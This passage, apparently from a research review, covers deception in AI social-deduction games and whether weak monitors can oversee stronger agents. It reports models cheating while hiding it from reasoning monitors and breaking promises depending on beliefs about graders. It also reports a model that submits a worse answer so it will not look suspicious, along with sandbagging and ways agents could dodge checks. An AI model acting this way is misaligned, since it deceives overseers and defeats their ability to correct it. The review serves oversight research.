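The number of impostors affected the results more than the choice of model did. Adding a second impostor to a game with four crewmates cut the crewmates' win rate from 94% to 46%. When Mirakhor had two models swap roles, the crewmates won regardless of which model played them in 26 of 37 pairs.

A weak opponent can also make a model look like a good liar. When models played against themselves, the smallest Llama model had the highest win rate as an impostor, at 60%, but it also had the lowest detection score, so its impostors were playing against the worst detectives.

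Mirakhor's simulator also did some of the reasoning for both sides. It checked players' claims about where they had been and could send listeners a message that a claim was a lie, so a crewmate who received one didn't need to think about the impostor's mind. After a kill, the simulator gave the impostor an alibi and a choice of three cover stories, because impostors without this help sometimes confessed. It also rejected statements that gave the impostor away or made impossible claims. With this check on, 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a false alibi, compared with 17.8% without it.

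Talk matters more in some games than in others. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that in Hoodwinked, a text game from 2023, stronger models deceived better mainly because they argued more persuasively. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that impostors in 1,100 games of *Among Us* mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and that deception rarely helped them win.

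Companies also train models to be honest, so a low deception score may reflect unwillingness as well as inability. Hagendorff had to work around ChatGPT's refusals to get answers about the burglar. In versions of the stories with no burglar and no stated goal, GPT-4 named the wrong room in 0.4% of cases, but in 60% after a prompt that encouraged ruthless self-interest. The prompt presumably did not change its ability to work out what the other person would believe.

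*WOLF* (2025), a study of the game Werewolf, avoids some of these problems by labeling each statement according to whether the speaker meant it to deceive and whether the other players thought it was deceptive. Researchers can then see which lies the players caught, regardless of who won the game. But the labels can't show whether a player who caught a lie had worked out the liar's plan or only noticed something odd.

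### Does more reasoning help one side more?

To connect these scores with depth of reasoning, researchers would need to vary that depth on one side and keep the other side fixed, which none of these game studies does. The closest comparison in Mirakhor's results involves three models that played both with and without extra reasoning. The second column shows how much crewmates' suspicion of an impostor rose during a meeting.

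| Model (2026), without and with extra reasoning | Detection score | Rise in suspicion, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.818, 0.851 | 3.4, 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.845, 0.856 | 7.8, 12.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.809, 0.822 | 3.7, 5.6 |

All three models detected impostors slightly better with extra reasoning, and their impostors drew more suspicion. The 2025 ratings of reasoning models would suggest the opposite. But each model played against itself, so the crewmates and the impostors both had the extra reasoning. Better crewmates could explain both changes, even if the impostors had also become better liars.

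A fixed judge would remove that problem. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) uses GPT-4-Turbo as a fixed judge, which reads transcripts of Mafia games and tries to name the two mafia members. However, the study compares human liars with language models, not liars who reason shallowly about other minds with those who reason deeply.

Hagendorff's step-by-step prompt comes closer to changing only one side's reasoning, because the story fixes how the burglar reasons. With the prompt, GPT-4 managed a double bluff in 70% of the room stories, up from 12%. This shows that a prompt can take a model from step 2 to step 4 as a liar, but not how much deeper a judge would then have to reason, since the burglar is only a character in the prompt. To find out, researchers could prompt liars to reason to step 2 or step 4 and judges to step 1 or step 3, check that they did, and test every pairing of liar and judge.

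## What follows for a monitor weaker than the agent it watches?

A monitor is an observer whose job is to watch an AI system and flag certain kinds of behaviour. It is usually weaker than the agent it watches, because capable models are expensive to run and developers may not trust them to report on one another. If deeper reasoning helps a deceiver, this looks like a serious problem. The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

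1. The agent can simulate the monitor, and so can work out what the monitor will conclude from each action.
2. The monitor cannot simulate the agent.
3. An agent in this position can find a way to misbehave that the monitor will take for normal behaviour.
4. A monitor weaker than the agent will therefore be fooled.

This argument is a version of Alon and colleagues' claim that shallower agents are doomed to be manipulated. Each of its premises can be false, but the monitored agent also has ways to make them true.

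### Does the agent know its monitor?

An agent can simulate a monitor only if it knows what the monitor is looking for and what evidence the monitor has. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) models an AI system that is wrong about both. It uses influence diagrams, in which arrows between chance events, decisions and payoffs show what affects what, and what each player can see when making a decision. Usually all the players share one correct diagram, but in this model each player has its own, along with beliefs about the other players' diagrams, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on.

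In their main example, an AI system has a 10% chance of being highly capable. It knows its own capability and reports it as high or low, truthfully or not. A human then decides whether to deploy it. The AI gains 1 if the human deploys it and loses 1 otherwise. It thinks it is taking a test for dangerous capabilities, but the human is testing its honesty.

| | The real test | The test the AI thinks it is taking |
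|---|---|---|
| Can the human see the AI's true capability? | Yes | No |
| Human's payoff for deploying the AI | 1 if its report is honest, −5 if not | 1 if its capability is low, −5 if high |
| Human's payoff for not deploying it | 0 | 0 |

Foxabbott and colleagues solve the example by starting from the innermost belief and working outwards:

1. The AI assumes that the human expects a truthful report. In the test it has in mind, such a human would deploy any system that reports low capability.
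2. The AI therefore reports low capability whatever the truth is.
3. The human, who knows what the AI believes, expects this. The human compares the report with the true capability and deploys the AI only if they match.

A highly capable AI therefore hides its ability, and the human rejects it. If it had told the truth, the human would have deployed it.

The human in this example understands the AI's beliefs but doesn't need to. Anyone who can see the true capability does best to deploy only honest systems, whatever the AI is thinking, and earns 0.9 on average. If the human couldn't see it, the AI would always report low capability, and deploying it would still be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4. The human would then deploy every system, including the one in ten that had lied, despite understanding the AI's plan perfectly. The human's advantage comes from evidence the AI doesn't know about,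 like fingerprints that a police interviewer hasn't mentioned to a suspect.

Standard models of private information can't represent this example. In those models, players start with the same beliefs and come to differ only by learning different things. Here the AI assigns zero probability to the real test, while the human is certain of it, and no shared starting beliefs could lead to both views.

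The example is hypothetical, but real models also act on false beliefs about whoever is judging them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. Their definition of a grader also covers a monitor that watches the model in use. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

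In the test, each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, even though the researchers had invented those preferences. An agent's false beliefs about its monitor can help a weak monitor, because the agent may behave well for no good reason or misbehave where the monitor can easily see it. But an agent that behaves well only because it expects a check may stop when it expects none. A monitor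 also shouldn't count on the agent's mistakes lasting. Højmark and colleagues note that current models sometimes misjudge whether a grader is present, and that further training usually reduces such mistakes.

### Noticing without following the plan

The second premise matters less if the monitor only has to notice misbehaviour. Tom's mother caught him out without working out his plan, because he mentioned an apple that she hadn't. How much a monitor can notice depends first on its evidence. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the limit for any monitor that reads a single transcript:

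$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

Balanced accuracy averages the share of violations that the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases that it passes. P₀ describes how often each possible transcript appears in innocent cases, and P₁ describes the same for violations. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart P₀ and P₁ are. It is 0 if innocent cases and violations produce exactly the same mix of transcripts, in which case even a monitor of unlimited ability can only guess, and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

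Xu tested how close nine language models came to this limit. They ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, so all were well behind the best models of 2026. Each read a conversation in which an assistant gave a customer a personal detail, and had to say whether the detail belonged to somebody else. When the wrong detail was as plausible as the right one, all nine models did no better than chance, which was the best possible result. In the easiest cases, the wrong detail was the wrong kind of information, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program made no errors on these cases, but the models averaged only 60.9%.

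More capable models were not clearly better, though nine models are too few to reveal a small difference. Xu's simple instruction to check whether the detail was the right kind of thing helped much more, raising the models' average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

Some violations, such as sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test), don't show in a single transcript because they consist of behaving differently in two situations. A monitor can look for these by comparing two runs. Xu asked the models to imagine how the assistant would have answered if the other customer's data had been different, and they scored 50.4%, no better than guessing. When Xu reran the request with different data and gave the models a rule for comparing the answers, they scored 90%. This is a good reply to the second premise, because even if a weak monitor can't simulate the agent, the people who operate it can run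 the agent again.

The leaks in this study came from faulty systems, not from a deceiver who chose where to hide them, and that choice would matter. A check that compared only the detail the customer had asked for caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail, but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. A check that compared everything caught 90.4% of leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of innocent replies.

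### Reading the agent's reasoning

In a cheap-talk game, the receiver learns only what the sender decides to say. A monitor can often see more, such as the agent's action logs and its chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). If the agent writes down its plan, the monitor can read it instead of inferring it.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including work by Guan and others at OpenAI in 2025, in which access to this text often made monitoring much more accurate. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites Guan and others for the point that monitors may still miss actions that matter for safety.

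The reasoning a monitor reads has to be understandable and reasonably complete. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer). Leading models scored highly on hard problems. Emmons and colleagues warn that their method measures how models reason by default and can't replace testing models that try to evade a monitor.

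Training can easily damage this source of evidence. Anwar and colleagues studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating and wrongly flagged 2.9% of its other solutions, so a flagged solution was less likely to involve cheating than an unflagged one.

They then retrained the model to write more informative reasoning. For each task, the model made n attempts, each with its own reasoning and output, and attempt i earned the reward

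$$r_i = \frac{\log p_i - \log \bar{p}_i}{L_i}$$

Here p is the probability the model gives an output after the reasoning that led to it, p̄ is the average probability it gives that output after the reasoning from each of the n attempts, and L is the output's length. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. Averaged over many attempts, the reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which also measured how much a fruit buyer's choice revealed about her tastes. A separate penalty discouraged the model from developing a private code by changing what a given piece of reasoning led to.

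After this training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9% of other solutions. This is a large improvement, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating. The model received no feedback from any monitor during training, so it couldn't use the training to learn how a particular monitor worked.

Models can also act on reasoning they don't write down. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, the two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

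### Reading internal states

A monitor may also use a probe, a small program that looks for signs of lying in the numbers a model computes internally. A probe has no theory of mind. It learns from examples how these numbers differ between lies and honest statements.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested three detectors that used a model's internal numbers or the probabilities it gave to its answers. They first told models to lie about facts the models knew, then trained models to keep a secret, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and deny it when asked. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.50.

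| Detector | Lies that a prompt asked for | Lies that came from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe applied to the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied to the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Pattern of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Across 31 models, detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had asked for the lie, so greater ability doesn't necessarily make an agent harder to read. But the detectors did much worse on trained-in lies, which suggests that they had partly learned to recognize when a model was following an instruction to lie. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. This score overstates its ability, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies in which the reasoning showed that the lying model knew the truth.

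Better probes have since recovered much of the loss. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. One of the new probes had a median AUROC of 91% across eight secrets, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Results for single secrets ranged from 63% to 99.7%. The best of the earlier detectors had reached about 75% on similar models, but the two studies chose their lies differently, so the comparison is rough.

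These probes can catch lies that no reader of the transcript could. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one model and false for the other. The probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 99.5%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents that were secretly working on a second task alongside the one the user requested. The best probe scored 98.7% on one set of these tests, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The difference was much larger when each detector wrongly flagged 1% of innocent steps. One probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's secret steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did.

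A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deception when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 97.9%. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsified results when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. The probe also read the internal states of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts written by Gemini, so it could pick up signs of deception in Gemini's words but not anything Gemini had not written.

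These results come from agents that had not practiced fooling the probe. Cooney and colleagues call this a limitation of their study and suggest training models directly against detectors.

### Weaker in general, or weaker at this task?

A monitor can be less capable overall than the agent and still reason about beliefs nested as deeply as the task requires. Models that listed who knew about each event and left the rest to an ordinary program answered questions about nested beliefs much better than they did alone. General ability may also help one side more than the other.

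Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this in four games between an overseer and a model trying to get past it. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models that argue opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, a fictional AI tries to escape from its company while a monitor tries to stop it. They compared each model's performance in each role with its general ability, taken from a public ranking based on people's votes.

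| Game | Effect of general ability on the deceiver | Effect on the overseer | Estimated success of an overseer 400 points weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improves | Improves faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Almost none | Improves | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Improves quickly | Improves slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Almost none | Improves | 9.4% |

In three of the four games, general ability helped the overseer more than the deceiver. In the fourth, better models were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding flaws. Overseers missed about the same share of working flaws whichever model had written them.

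The last column is still discouraging, because a judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing. Engels and colleagues calculated these figures from fitted trends. They also considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three checks that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed only 51% of the time.

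These figures support the pessimistic conclusion more than the argument for it. A weak overseer usually lost, but the study didn't measure how deeply either side reasoned about the other. An overseer may understand deceivers well and still miss a flaw because it doesn't understand the program. The overseers also had only text to examine, without a probe or a second run.

### Sixty chances to get caught

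A weak monitor may have many chances. Suppose it flags a bad act only 5% of the time, and the agent needs 60 such acts to reach its goal. If each act has the same chance of a flag regardless of the others, the probability that all 60 go unflagged is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

or about 4.6%. The monitor therefore flags the agent at least once in 95% of cases, although it misses nearly everything the agent does.

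False alarms add up in the same way. If the monitor also flags 1% of innocent acts, it has about a 45% chance of flagging an honest agent at least once in 60 acts, so someone has to investigate each flag before acting on it. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) uses the same arithmetic against monitors. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, at least one of 60 independent acts has a 45% chance of falling outside its coverage. Repetition therefore helps the agent when one success is enough to do the damage, although it helps the monitor when one flag is enough to stop the agent.

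The 4.6% figure depends on the acts being independent, and a deceiver can change that by choosing when to act. In each row of the next table, the monitor flags an average of 5% of acts if the agent acts at random times.

| Where the 5% comes from | Probability that 60 acts go unflagged |
|---|---|
| The monitor checks one occasion in ten and catches half of what it checks, and the agent can't tell which occasions it checks | 4.6% |
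| The same, but the agent recognises and avoids nine in ten of the checks | 72% |
| The same, but the agent avoids every check | 100% |
| There is a 5% chance that the monitor can recognise this kind of act, in which case it always does | 95% |

An agent that knows its monitor well can exploit the second and third cases. The monitor can make this harder by choosing its checks at random and in secret.

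Random checks don't help in the last case, because a monitor that fails to recognise an act once will fail every time. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes work by Yang and others on what they call weak-to-strong deception, in which a strong model behaves well where its weak supervisor can judge it and badly where the supervisor can't. An agent may not need much theory of mind to do this, since it only has to learn which acts the supervisor doesn't object to.

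A probe can also miss a deceptive model if it is used at the wrong time. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, so a test run only with free users would have cleared the model. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to a free user, in which case there was no lie to detect.

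### Normal behaviour and weak penalties

An agent can also try to look normal. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is step 2 reasoning about a monitor. The disguise also reduced what the model gained from cheating, as deceptive senders in the ultimatum game had to make better offers to pass the receiver's tests.

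The agent gives up nothing by using the disguise when the monitor can't tell good work from bad. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the model grading it accepted the answer. If right and wrong answers look alike to the monitor, Xu's limit applies and deeper reasoning won't help. The monitor needs another way to check the answer, such as running the program or measuring the result.

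Even reliable detection deters an agent only if the agent has something to lose by being caught, and it is unclear what an AI system would count as a loss. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pleases its graders only to protect some other goal has no reason to keep doing so once the graders can no longer affect that goal.

A monitor facing such an agent has to prevent the harm, so it must raise a flag early enough for somebody to act on it. If the damage takes 20 acts, a monitor that flags 5% of such acts will miss all 20 of them 36% of the time, even if the flags are independent. If one act is enough, the monitor will miss it 95% of the time.
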